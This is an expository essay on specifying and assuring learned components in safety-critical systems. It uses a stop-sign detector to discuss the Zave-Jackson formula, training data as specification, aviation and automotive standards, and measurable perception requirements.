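# Mismatch between requirements and training data, and how to justify that a learned component meets its requirements

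## Requirements, specifications and learned components

In ordinary software development, a programmer reads a description of what a program has to do and writes instructions that do it. In machine learning, engineers collect examples of inputs together with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the examples reasonably well. In a larger system, a *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained this way. The examples largely replace a written description, and the model may learn something different from what the designers intended. Testing it on more examples of the same kind may not reveal the difference. Anyone who wants to rely on such a component in a car or an aircraft therefore needs reasons besides these tests to believe that it does its job.

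Suppose a company builds a stop-sign detector for a car that brakes by itself. Its planning document contains the requirement "recognise every stop sign in time to halt". The engineers gather photographs of roads, pay people to mark the ones that contain a stop sign, and train a model on the result. The training software receives only pixel values and marks, and neither contains anything that corresponds to "every" or "in time to halt". A photograph of a sign doesn't record how fast a car was approaching it, for example. If the people who marked the photographs passed over signs half hidden by branches, the component was, in effect, trained to pass over them too.

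### The step from specification to requirement

The planning sentence also mixes things that requirements engineers prefer to keep separate. A *requirement* states what the stakeholders want to be true in the world once the system operates. A *specification* describes how the system or component must behave at its interface with its surroundings so that the requirement is met. *Domain assumptions* are the facts about those surroundings needed to conclude that a system meeting the specification will also meet the requirement. The distinction comes from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, and Zave dates its mature form to their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the 1997 definitions, classifies the terms by grammatical mood, with requirements and specifications expressing wishes and domain assumptions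 stating what is true regardless of what the machine does.

One line, often called the Zave-Jackson formula, connects them:

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If the domain assumptions D are true and the system behaves as the specification S describes, the requirement R must also be true.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants the machine not to keep out anyone who has paid. The controlling computer cannot observe people entering. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. "Entries never exceed payments" is therefore a sound requirement but cannot serve as the computer's specification. Jackson and Zave derive a specification from it using facts about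 the mechanism. Every entry follows a push, so if pushes never exceed coins, entries cannot exceed coins either. Nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. The computer can therefore satisfy the first requirement by locking the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and leaving it locked until another coin drops. If the damping wore out, a quick visitor could get in free even though the computer still met its specification.

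For the car, one requirement, one specification and one domain assumption might read as follows:

- R: the car comes to rest at the line at every stop sign that governs its lane.
- S: whenever the camera image contains such a sign, the detector reports it at once to the braking controller.
- D: every such sign comes into view while the car still has room to stop, and the controller and brakes stop the car whenever the detector reports a sign.

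The controller and brakes appear under D because they are part of the detector's environment. If a hedge hides a sign until the last few metres, D is false, and the car runs the sign even though the detector satisfies S.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for such breakdowns in a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventionally programmed braking controller. They varied the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. The car sometimes failed to brake properly, including in cases with small children, people crossing from left to right, or poor weather. They count a failure against the system only when the scenario lies within the conditions its makers meant to cover. They instead treat failures in extreme fog as evidence that the makers had not defined the limits of D carefully enough.

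The S in the list above does not meet Jackson and Zave's strict definition of a specification, which may mention only what the machine shares with its environment. The detector and the road share pixel values, not stop signs. A strict specification would therefore have to pick out the arrays of pixel values that call for a report, and nobody knows how to write that down. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, also uses stop signs as an example and concludes that no specification a developer could act on identifies all and only the images that contain one. The turnstile did not raise this difficulty because the coin slot recognised valid coins and sent the computer a clean signal. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, holds that an implementer should be able to build the machine from the specification without knowing anything further about the environment,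 but an engineer who receives the S above still has to know what stop signs look like.

Berry keeps the formula but argues that, for a learned component, D must include the claim that the training data are true and representative of the world in which the component will run. Only observation can support this claim, so the truth of the whole formula becomes an empirical matter, despite its formal appearance. The turnstile example also depended on observation, since someone had to measure the damping, but a claim about one hydraulic part is much easier to check than a claim that a collection of photographs represents the roads.

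### Refinement, verification and validation

Developers of conventional safety-critical software turn requirements into a program in stages. Regulators recognise DO-178C as guidance for airborne software, and *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers first allocate some of the system requirements to software. Developers refine these into *high-level requirements*, which state what the software has to do, and then, for all but the least critical software covered, into more detailed *low-level requirements*. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Developers have to show that each item complies with the one above it, and they keep records that trace one to the other. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains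 DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an Electronic Design interview, the certification specialist describes low-level requirements as detailed enough for programmers to write the software from them directly.

The car's braking controller would fit this scheme well. A high-level requirement might be that the controller stops the car at the line when it receives a report of a stop sign. A low-level requirement might be that, in every cycle, the controller divides the square of the car's speed by twice the remaining distance and sends the result to the brakes as the demanded deceleration. A programmer could turn the low-level requirement into code without knowing anything about driving.

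The detector has a high-level requirement too, namely to report every stop sign, but nothing like the instruction about speed and distance stands beneath it. The engineers go straight from the high-level requirement to collecting photographs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what this does to the main safety standard for road vehicles. Crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they observe that the standard rests on an assumption: developers specify each component's behaviour in full and can verify each refinement against its specification. A training set used in place of a specification breaks the assumption, because the set is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues do not take this to mean that developers can specify nothing. Developers can still trace the high-level requirement to the hazards behind it and write down what data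 they need. They can also state partial properties, such as a maximum height for anything the system classifies as a pedestrian, and use these to filter out some false reports. (Whether the training set itself deserves the name "specification" is a matter of dispute.)

The missing layer matters for both *verification*, which checks that a component conforms to its specification, and *validation*, which checks that the specification or the finished system meets the actual need. For the turnstile, someone verifies the computer by timing its lock signals, and validates the whole system by standing at the gate and seeing whether anyone gets in free. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Holloway and Graydon note that software might satisfy its high-level requirements and still not perform its intended function, if those requirements were a poor refinement of the system requirements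 above them. DO-178C does not deal with this on its own; the argument they reconstruct depends on a separate safety assessment of the whole system.

A learned component is harder to verify because engineers have no full specification that says what it should do with every input. They can check the detector against a partial property or a set of labelled images, but neither determines what it should do with the next image from the road.

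### Learning from labelled examples

The detector's makers use *supervised learning*. Each example consists of an input, here a photograph, and a *label*, the output that somebody recorded as correct for it, here "stop sign" or "no stop sign". The model is a formula with many adjustable values. For each example, a *loss function* gives a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label, and the training algorithm changes the values in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples. The makers want the model to *generalise*, which means to give correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. They estimate how well it does this by holding back some labelled photographs as a test set and counting the model's errors on them.

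A low loss on the training examples does not verify the component. Salay and colleagues point out that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, so agreement with that set is the expected result of training. This agreement may not extend to other inputs, because the set contains only some of the inputs the component will meet, and these may not be typical. The model may also *overfit*, learning details specific to the training photographs rather than features of stop signs in general. Even a representative set may contain very few of the cases that matter most for safety, because such cases tend to be rare.

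### Where the outputs can part

A little notation helps to keep the possible departures separate. For an input x, here one camera image:

- r(x) is the output that the requirement demands, which is to say the report the detector has to make if the car is to halt where it should;
- t(x) is the output that the labels teach, roughly the answer that the same labellers, working under the same instructions, would record for x;
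- h(x) is the output that the trained model gives.

A car should stop at a badly faded stop sign, so for an image x of one, r(x) is "stop sign". If the labellers skipped faded signs, t(x) is "no stop sign", and a model that fits the training data well will also output "no stop sign". If the test set includes this image with a label from the same labellers, the test will count that output as correct.

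The *disagreement rate* d(f, g) is the probability that f and g give different outputs on an input drawn from operation, that is, from the stream of images the car will actually meet:

d(f, g) = Pr[ f(X) ≠ g(X) ]

The number that the makers care about is d(h, r). Since h can differ from r only on an image where h differs from t or t differs from r,

d(h, r) ≤ d(h, t) + d(t, r)

If the model disagrees with the labels on 1 image in 100, and the labels disagree with the requirement on 2 in 100, then the model disagrees with the requirement on at least 1 and at most 3 images in 100. The minimum is 1 because the model can correct at most half of the labelling mistakes. A test set with labels from the same source gives an estimate of d(h, t) alone, and only if its images resemble those met in operation. Even a precise estimate of d(h, t) gives no useful upper bound on d(h, r) without a reason to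 think that d(t, r) is small.

The rate gives a missed sign the same weight as a false alarm. It is also an average, so a detector that fails at every snow-covered sign can still have an excellent rate in a country where snow is rare.

For some inputs r(x) may be undefined. The makers wrote "every stop sign" and perhaps never considered a sign lying in the back of a pick-up truck, or a photograph of one on a billboard. Until they decide what they want, no output for such an image is right or wrong. Other images may be too dark for anyone to say what they show. Labelled examples also hardly settle t(x) if none of them resemble x. The trained model still produces some output for every image, and the output looks the same whether or not anyone decided what it should be. An undefined r(x) is different from an r(x) that everyone agrees on but nobody can capture in a rule. Salay and colleagues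 cite evidence that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. This is a large part of why engineers use learning for such tasks.

We can now ask two fairly precise questions about learned components. Why does t or h differ from r? What could justify claiming that h is close enough to r for the purpose at hand?

Engineers in several safety-critical industries answer the second kind of question with an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated context. When the requirements concern safety, they call it a safety case. Holloway and Graydon deliberately leave words such as "compelling" and "valid" out of the definition, because a document can be a safety case even if evaluation shows it to be a poor one. A case includes claims, evidence, the reasoning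 that connects them, and assumptions. Their example of an assumption is relevant to the stop-sign detector: engineers who argue that they have eliminated every identified hazard may be assuming that they identified every credible hazard.

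## Whether a training set is a specification

Engineers who write about safety-critical machine learning often call the training data a specification, or part of one. If they are right, reviewers can check the data against the high-level requirement and then the model against the data, much as they do with ordinary software. Otherwise, a component could pass both checks and still not do what its makers need, because neither check would have covered most of the inputs it will receive.

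### Training data in the place of low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, make the claim explicitly. They work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and they start from the "4+1" principles, a 2013 distillation of what the standards for safety-related software have in common. The principles ask developers to:

- P1: identify the safety requirements at the level of the whole system;
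- P2: keep the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones;
- P3: show that the implementation satisfies them;
- P4: identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces;
- P4+1: establish as much confidence in the software as its contribution to the system's risk calls for.

Banks and Ashmore think that current practice in machine learning can adequately satisfy only P1 and P4+1. It falls short on P2 because nobody can set out the component's exact behaviour in low-level requirements. It falls short on P3 because verification cannot then confirm that behaviour, and on P4 because developers cannot predict the behaviour well enough to find the hazards in it. They give no separate argument for P4+1, and it is hard to see where the confidence would come from if P3 is not satisfied. Perhaps they mean only that developers can still work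 out how much confidence the component needs.

Their proposal concerns P2. Since the training data determine the behaviour, they suggest treating the data as "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements). They then take the properties that low-level requirements must have under DO-178C, such as consistency and compliance with higher-level requirements, and derive from them nine areas in which developers need confidence in their data.

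A fictional unmanned aircraft that lands on unprepared strips illustrates the proposal. A neural network reads the aircraft's accelerations, height and airspeed, and classifies its status as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The high-level requirement is little more than this, and the low-level requirements are labelled recordings of landings. A very smooth landing in wet conditions may produce nearly the same readings as flight, but it is labelled "landing". A reviewer who found two low-level requirements in conflict like this would send them back. Banks and Ashmore want developers to look for such conflicts in the data, and note that designers may have to add a sensor to resolve one.

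In the University of York blog post *The importance of intent*, Ashmore explains what keeping the intent of a requirement involves. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only when it is on the ground. An engineer might fit a weight switch to each main wheel strut and have the system report "on the ground" when both give a signal. A damaged switch would defeat this rule, so the engineer might also accept one signal combined with a wheel turning above some speed. But a crosswind can bring the aircraft down with its weight on one strut, and on a wet runway the wheels may aquaplane instead of turning. Nobody writes such rules for a learned component, but Ashmore still recommends thinking of the cases, then asking how the training data represent each one and how verification addresses it.

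*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes treating the specification of the test data as the statement of what the model has to do. Engineers usually collect one body of data and divide it into training and test sets. Under this proposal, they first specify the test data, based on the conditions in which the system will operate. In the paper's example, 40% of the test images come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own target. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. The engineers then build whatever training data will get a model to these targets.

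On this view the training data are "a large indirect part of the design specification", because engineers choose the data that shape the model's parameters, which are too many to set by hand. Kuwajima and colleagues knew of no widely accepted process for choosing the data. The difficulty seems to persist. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues call specifying data requirements a continuing challenge, and Bennaceur and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still needs a systematic process for reasoning about the requirements of machine-learning systems.

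In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, a group from French rail, aerospace and automotive companies, studied a system that reads the light signals beside a railway track. They describe its dataset as "to some extent" an explicit, or enumerated, version of the high-level specification. Someone therefore has to validate every input-output pair against the specification before training begins.

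Elsewhere in the same paper, Picard and colleagues compare the role of data in machine learning to that of binary code in classical systems. This fits poorly with comparing data to a specification, since engineers check binary code against a specification. Their contrast with aircraft navigation databases helps explain why they make both comparisons. The contents of such a database strongly affect where an aircraft flies, but program code still describes the set of possible behaviours, and engineers can verify some properties from the code alone. For a learned component, the data also largely take over the code's role of describing the possible behaviours.

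### The completeness objection

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, took the opposing view in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. The road-vehicle standard follows the V-model, in which each level of description refines the one above it, and verification shows that the refinement neither contradicts the level above nor adds behaviour to it. For a camera-based assistance system, engineers might have thousands of hours of classified driving. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that even this covers a very small part of all possible situations, and that nothing yet specifies the rest. They call the samples a "partial specification" and conclude that the chain of refinement from the safety goals to the software has a gap.

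The gap also weakens the tests. Engineers can test that every untrained neuron in a network works as it should, but this does not show whether the trained network will recognise an obstacle. From the standpoint of software design, any implementation that handles the example data correctly is basically correct, even if it later violates a safety goal on the road.

Salay and colleagues build on this analysis when they object that a training set is necessarily incomplete. They would change the standard rather than exclude learned components. The standard could require conventional programming for functions that developers can specify fully, but it should accept partial specifications for perception.

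Even a complete specification can fail to secure the requirement. Spanfelner and colleagues themselves give an example. The designers of an airbag had defined an accident as acceleration beyond a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and the driver had an accident. As far as anyone could tell, the software implemented its specification correctly. In terms of the Zave-Jackson formula, the false domain assumption was that only accidents produce such accelerations.

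Spanfelner and colleagues answer that an engineer can examine the airbag rule before anyone builds the system and estimate which events besides accidents would trigger it. A learned component's rule is formed only during training, so nobody can judge it in advance.

### Measures, criteria and context of use

Kästner, whose 2020 article Berry summarises, treats the engineering of training data as part of requirements engineering rather than implementation. On this view, the data are part of the specification, and asking the customer whether the data yield the right behaviour is a form of validation. In the notation introduced earlier, checking the model h against the labels' answers t is verification, and checking t against the requirement's answers r is validation. The detector that learned to skip faded signs passes verification, and the fault is in the specification.

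Berry himself gives the data less weight. In his view, a specification for a learned component consists of the measures used to evaluate it, the criteria for acceptable values, and the information about its context of use that people need to set those criteria. He also includes the training data, because the component depends on them, but they do not determine whether it is acceptable.

He illustrates this with a program that picks out images containing a stop sign. Given 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, it returns 400, and 190 of those contain one. Its *recall*, the share of the images with a stop sign that it returns, is 190/200, or 95%. Its *precision*, the share of the returned images that contain a stop sign, is 190/400, or 47.5%.

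If the company uses the program to collect training images for its car, the low precision is tolerable. People can go through the 400 images it returns and discard the 210 mistakes, which is much less work than searching all 1,000. If the same program runs in the car, that precision is unacceptable, because nobody has time to check a report before the car brakes, and false reports would cause needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions.

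The program's recall is a bigger problem than the example suggests. For the office use, Berry says that recall after vetting should be higher than people achieve unaided. Vetting cannot recover the 10 missed signs, because they are among the 600 images that nobody looks at again. The program therefore passes only if people find fewer than 95% of the signs. Berry guesses that they find about 99%, but notes that someone needs to test this. If his guess is right, the program fails in both uses, and in the office use it fails because of its recall rather than its low precision.

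Precision also depends on the proportion of images that contain a sign. The program wrongly reported a sign in 210 of the 800 images without one, about 26%. If only 1 in 100 images from the road contained a sign and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4 in 100 of its reports would be correct. A precision figure in a specification therefore means little unless the specification also gives this proportion.

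Berry's form of specification is useful because engineers can check a component against it. But it does not determine the right output for any particular image, and two detectors with equal recall may miss different signs. It also relies on examples, because someone has to label the images used to compute the measures.

### Why finite data do not fix a function

The case against calling the data *the* specification rests on four premises:

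1. A training set is finite, and contains far fewer inputs than the component may meet.
2. Many functions agree with every example in the set and differ on other inputs.
3. The model's architecture, the loss function and the training procedure select the function that the component actually computes.
4. Some of the functions that agree with the set violate the requirement.

A toy camera whose images have nine pixels, each black or white, can produce 2⁹ = 512 different images. If engineers label 500 of them, 12 remain unlabelled. A function can answer "sign" or "no sign" for each of those 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different functions agree with every label. A real camera can produce vastly more images, and the labelled share is negligible.

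Anyone who knew what signs look like would reject most of the 4,096 functions as absurd, but the training set does not contain that knowledge. The training software has to use other criteria in its place, and these may be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues show sample points that come from a sine curve but that a straight line fits well. Between −0.2 and 0.2, for instance, the line y = x stays within 0.002 of y = sin x, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the sine is about 0.14. Engineers who have decided to fit a line cannot fix this by adjusting its slope and height.

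*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, distinguishes three ways a trained model can depart from its target. The chosen family of functions may not contain the target, as with the line and the sine. The function that best fits the sample may not be the best one in the family. The training algorithm may also fail to find the function that best fits the sample. Only the second error depends mainly on the choice of training data. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same set can produce different models, though these may behave similarly. Experiments are needed to determine how much they differ in use, and a later section discusses this.

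The argument fails without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. Every useful specification leaves some freedom. The zoo's turnstile could lock after 100 milliseconds or after 700 and still satisfy the requirement. The formula D, S ⊢ R means that *every* behaviour permitted by S satisfies R when D is true. A training set fails this test. If one of the toy camera's twelve unlabelled images shows a stop sign, half of the 4,096 permitted functions miss it.

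Berry's condition that the data are true and representative does not restore the entailment, because it is a claim about the examples and their source and does not exclude the bad functions. Assuming that the trained model generalizes correctly from the examples would exclude them, but then the domain assumptions D would contain what the engineers wanted to establish.

A training set also differs from an ordinary specification in that repeating an image may change the model, even though repeating a requirement doesn't change what a specification demands. Picard and colleagues allow engineers to depart from the proportions met in operation if this steers the system towards safety. That is sensible, but it treats the dataset as a way to produce behaviour as well as to describe it.

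### The whole training recipe

A defender of the data can accept all this and enlarge the specification. Let it include the dataset Z, the architecture, loss function and settings c, and the random seed s that fixes the chance elements of training. If the computation is repeatable, then

h = A(Z, c, s)

where A is the training algorithm, and exactly one function h results. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording all of this, down to the initial parameters and seeds, so that others can reproduce the training. The recipe no longer leaves any outputs open.

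If the training recipe is the specification, any model it produces conforms by definition, so verification only confirms that the engineers ran the training as recorded. A detector that misses every sign in the rain would pass. Validation then has to check the recipe against the requirement, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could do this by reading the recipe. The learning rate and the seed don't help the reviewer determine whether the car will notice a sign half covered by snow. Finding snowy signs among the training photographs is encouraging, but to learn what the component does with a new one, the reviewer has to run the training and test the model.

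Delseny and colleagues attempted something close to this check. They went through the steps of a typical development process, including details such as the choice of initial weights, to find where a poor choice could be made and how it would affect the system's safety. They report that tracing the effects on safety was "intractable in practice" because training is too opaque and complex, so they instead traced effects on intermediate properties such as robustness.

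The same white paper gives a partial counterexample, the Kalman filter, which aircraft use to estimate their position. It also depends heavily on empirical data, yet engineers have certified such filters with mathematical demonstration and tests. But a Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of what it tracks, so reviewers can reason about it using knowledge that doesn't come from the data. For a stop-sign detector, they have no comparable model of how signs produce pixel values.

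The recipe is therefore more like source code than a specification. It determines what the component does, and engineers have good reasons to record and control it, but they need a separate statement of what the component *should* do before they can judge whether the result is wrong.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Delseny and colleagues observe that a dataset may also introduce unexpected behaviours, and give this as one reason for considering it part of the system specification. This is a sound reason to control the dataset strictly. Taken literally, however, the argument would be self-defeating, because any unexpected behaviour the data produced would then count as specified.

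The US Federal Aviation Administration's work on "overarching properties" calls the relevant property *innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. In a conventional program, a reviewer can look for code that traces to no requirement, but a trained network has no parts that can be traced this way. Salay and colleagues note that even if units with distinct functions are identified inside a network, retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily.

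Picard and colleagues ask for innocuity in the dataset, meaning that it should specify nothing beyond the intended function unless the engineers show that the addition does not harm safety. Reviewers can look for photographs and labels that don't belong. But even if every pair belongs, the model may still learn an unwanted response to inputs for which the dataset specifies no response.

Suppose that the detector reports stop signs printed on roadside billboards, and that no billboard appears in the training data. Nothing in the training set makes this behaviour an error. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues recommends that engineers identify behaviours that training has added, assess their effect on safety, and then either write them into the specification or reject them. Rejecting the billboard behaviour seems easy, because a car that brakes for an advertisement on a fast road is a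 hazard. But engineers reach that decision by thinking about roads and collisions, and in doing so they settle what the requirement demands in a case they had not considered. They may then add billboards to the data and train again, which can introduce further behaviour. The white paper lists how to decide when to stop this loop among the open problems.

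## Turning a need into a measurable requirement

Developers can choose the wrong requirement for a detector before they collect any images. They can't test it against "recognise every stop sign in time to halt" until they decide how far away the sign may be, in how many camera frames the detector has to report it, and how many false alarms are tolerable. Each decision replaces part of what they want with something they can measure. If a replacement is poor, the detector can pass its tests while the car still runs stop signs.

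### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, define the *semantic gap* as the difference between the functionality people intend and the functionality they explicitly specify. They trace it to three root causes. The first is that the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. A city street has so many kinds of road user, and changes so much over time, that nobody can describe it completely at design time. The second is that the system itself is complex and unpredictable, with several sensors and a limited ability to interpret what they detect. The third is that people hand decisions over to the system, including decisions that used to depend on human interpretation, ethical judgement and respect for the law. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to take care near schools and leave the details to the pupil, but engineers who replace the driver have to specify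 those details themselves.

Learning from examples suits functions that engineers cannot write as rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that it turns the problem of deriving a specification into the problem of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intent. They describe a network that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a human and 67% of being a road sign.

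This is only partly right. In the example the intent is clear, because anyone who looks at the two frames knows what the answer should be. Learning does save engineers some specification work, because people who cannot write a rule for recognising pedestrians can still judge particular images, and engineers can use those judgements in a demonstration. But judging individual images doesn't settle how often the detector may be wrong or how early it has to report. Engineers have to write down both limits with or without machine learning, because otherwise they have nothing definite to demonstrate.

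Burton and colleagues also describe ways to narrow the gap. Manufacturers can restrict automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in a limited range of weather, or to city districts for which they have detailed maps, but this reduces what the car can do. They can also give learned components less to do and check them against other sensors, which adds parts and cost.

### Concepts that resist definition

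"Pedestrian" is the usual example of a word that engineers understand but cannot define. Delseny and colleagues start from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggest replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to reflect the actual intent. A car should also stop for people who are not going on foot, such as someone in a wheelchair or someone who has fallen in the road.

The better word still doesn't tell a programmer what to implement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the *grounding problem*. A logical formula can define a sufficient condition for "pedestrian" in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head, but nobody can specify those in terms of pixels either. The paper suggests specification languages better suited to images, such as deformable part models, which describe an object by how its parts look and how they can shift relative to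 one another. But engineers usually derive the parts' appearance from examples, so part of such a specification would again consist of data.

The maximum height that Salay and colleagues suggest for pedestrians is easier to state, but it can only remove false reports, because a detector that misses a child produces no report to check.

In a closed world, engineers can define a category by listing everything that belongs to it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that operates only in a simulator. Its developers went through the simulator's catalogue of objects and identified the pedestrians as adult men and women in casual or business casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. The list is complete because nobody else can appear in the simulator, but on a real road it would leave out girls.

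Mona Rahimi and her co-workers have tried to build such a list for the open world. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts like "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in both the dataset and the trained model. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, did this for datasets. Their program searches existing knowledge bases for text about a concept and extracts features that distinguish its varieties. It does the same for the images in a dataset, then reports the varieties that are missing or too rare. All three driving datasets they examined had such weaknesses. In related work, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) found that adding pedestrian images chosen this way met accuracy requirements better than "brute-force" learning did.

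An outside list is useful because examining a dataset alone does not show what is missing from it. But Barzamini and Rahimi report that only about 75% of the topics their program generated were relevant, so somebody has to sort them. The list also depends on what people have written about pedestrians, and writers may never mention the cases that confuse a camera. The list can show that the data should include people with umbrellas, but it does not specify how reliably the detector must recognise them.

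### Human performance as a standard

Even if nobody can define a car or a pedestrian, engineers can still ask how much an image may change before people stop recognising what it shows. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) first applied this idea to an object detector. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) developed it into requirements that a program can check.

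They measure *visual change*, Δᵥ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established score for how much of the original's visual information survives. They then state two requirements for each kind of change, such as frost or blur:

- *Correctness-preservation*: over all altered images with Δᵥ up to a threshold t_c, the component's accuracy is at least as high as on the originals.
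- *Prediction-preservation*: over all altered images with Δᵥ up to a threshold t_p, the component gives the same output as for the original at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

The second requirement can be checked without labels, because it compares the component's outputs with each other. It would catch the error in which the component classified the pedestrian correctly in one frame and as a road sign in the next.

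The thresholds come from an experiment with about 2,000 online participants. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change that could plausibly lead to an accident. For each kind, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. A participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". The threshold is the amount of change at which people begin to do significantly worse. For frost, it was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction.

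None of the 13 pre-trained models that they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some models fell well short. For example, changes in contrast reduced one model's accuracy on low-resolution images from 99.4% to 91.3%. For other models, the failure was due in large part to the statistical test. The widely used model ResNet50 scored 0.9953 on the original images and 0.9908 on images with added noise. It would have passed only if its drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors was zero or less, and the standard error was 0.0061. Even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed with that standard error, since 0.9953 − 1 + 1.645 × 0.0061 is about 0.005. A larger sample might have shown that some of these models met the requirements.

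The thresholds also apply to only one task and one population of images. On the low-resolution images, the frost threshold for correctness was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so the makers of a stop-sign detector would need to run their own experiment with images from their kind of camera. The participants had much less time than a driver approaching a sign, so the thresholds are probably too lenient.

A more basic limitation is that both requirements are relative. In an example Hu and colleagues use to explain correctness-preservation, ResNet50 satisfies the requirement although it recognises one in three original images and one in three brightened ones. Human performance can therefore help set the range of conditions in which a detector must keep working, but how well it must work in the first place is a separate decision.

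### The stop sign in numbers

In practice, engineers often make that decision from experience. Singh (2021), in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety*, notes that it is unclear whether and how inaccurate perception would violate a car's top-level safety goal. Experts therefore set conservative requirements and apply them everywhere, although a motorway may require both high recall and high precision, while high recall alone may be enough in a pedestrian zone.

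Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, try to derive the numbers instead. Their paper presents AMLAS, a process for building a safety case for a learned component, and uses a stop-sign detector as its worked example. They begin with the number of stop signs that a car may miss in 1,000 miles, which engineers might take from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car can expect to meet in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing a single sign. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the engineers next work out in how many frames the detector has to report it for the car to respond safely. The distance at which detection has to begin depends on the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance. The result is three requirements:

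- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign on the planned route, the probability that the detector reports one is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

In the Zave-Jackson scheme, these belong to the specification because they describe the detector's output rather than what happens on the road. They are far more useful than "every stop sign". But SR1 can be read in two ways, one of which allows the car to run stop signs.

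Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the camera takes 10 frames per second. The car covers the last 80 metres in 4 seconds if it doesn't slow down, so each sign appears in 40 frames. Over 100 signs that makes 4,000 frames, and a detector that is right in 95% of them misses 200. It might miss 2 frames at every sign. The car travels 4 metres in that time, which hardly matters, because stopping from 76 metres takes a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² from 80 metres. Another detector with the same 95% score might detect 95 of the signs in every frame and miss the other 5 in all 40 frames, in which case the car would drive through 5 stop signs.

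Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", so they probably want 95% for each sign separately, which would rule out the second detector. But a test engineer who counts frames across the whole test set gets the pooled figure. The dangerous pattern is also more plausible, because successive frames of a faded sign look alike, so a detector that fails on one is likely to fail on the next.

SR2 raises the same difficulty. At 10 frames per second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate just under 1% allows nearly 360 false detections per hour. If errors in different frames were independent, the car could wait for three detections in a row before braking, and the chance of three false ones at any given point would be about one in a million. But an advertisement that resembles a stop sign may produce a false detection in every frame until the car passes it.

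*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses persistent errors in a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway. Under one requirement, the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Other requirements limit missed and false lane markings, also taking into account how long the errors last. A similar limit on consecutive misses would fix SR1.

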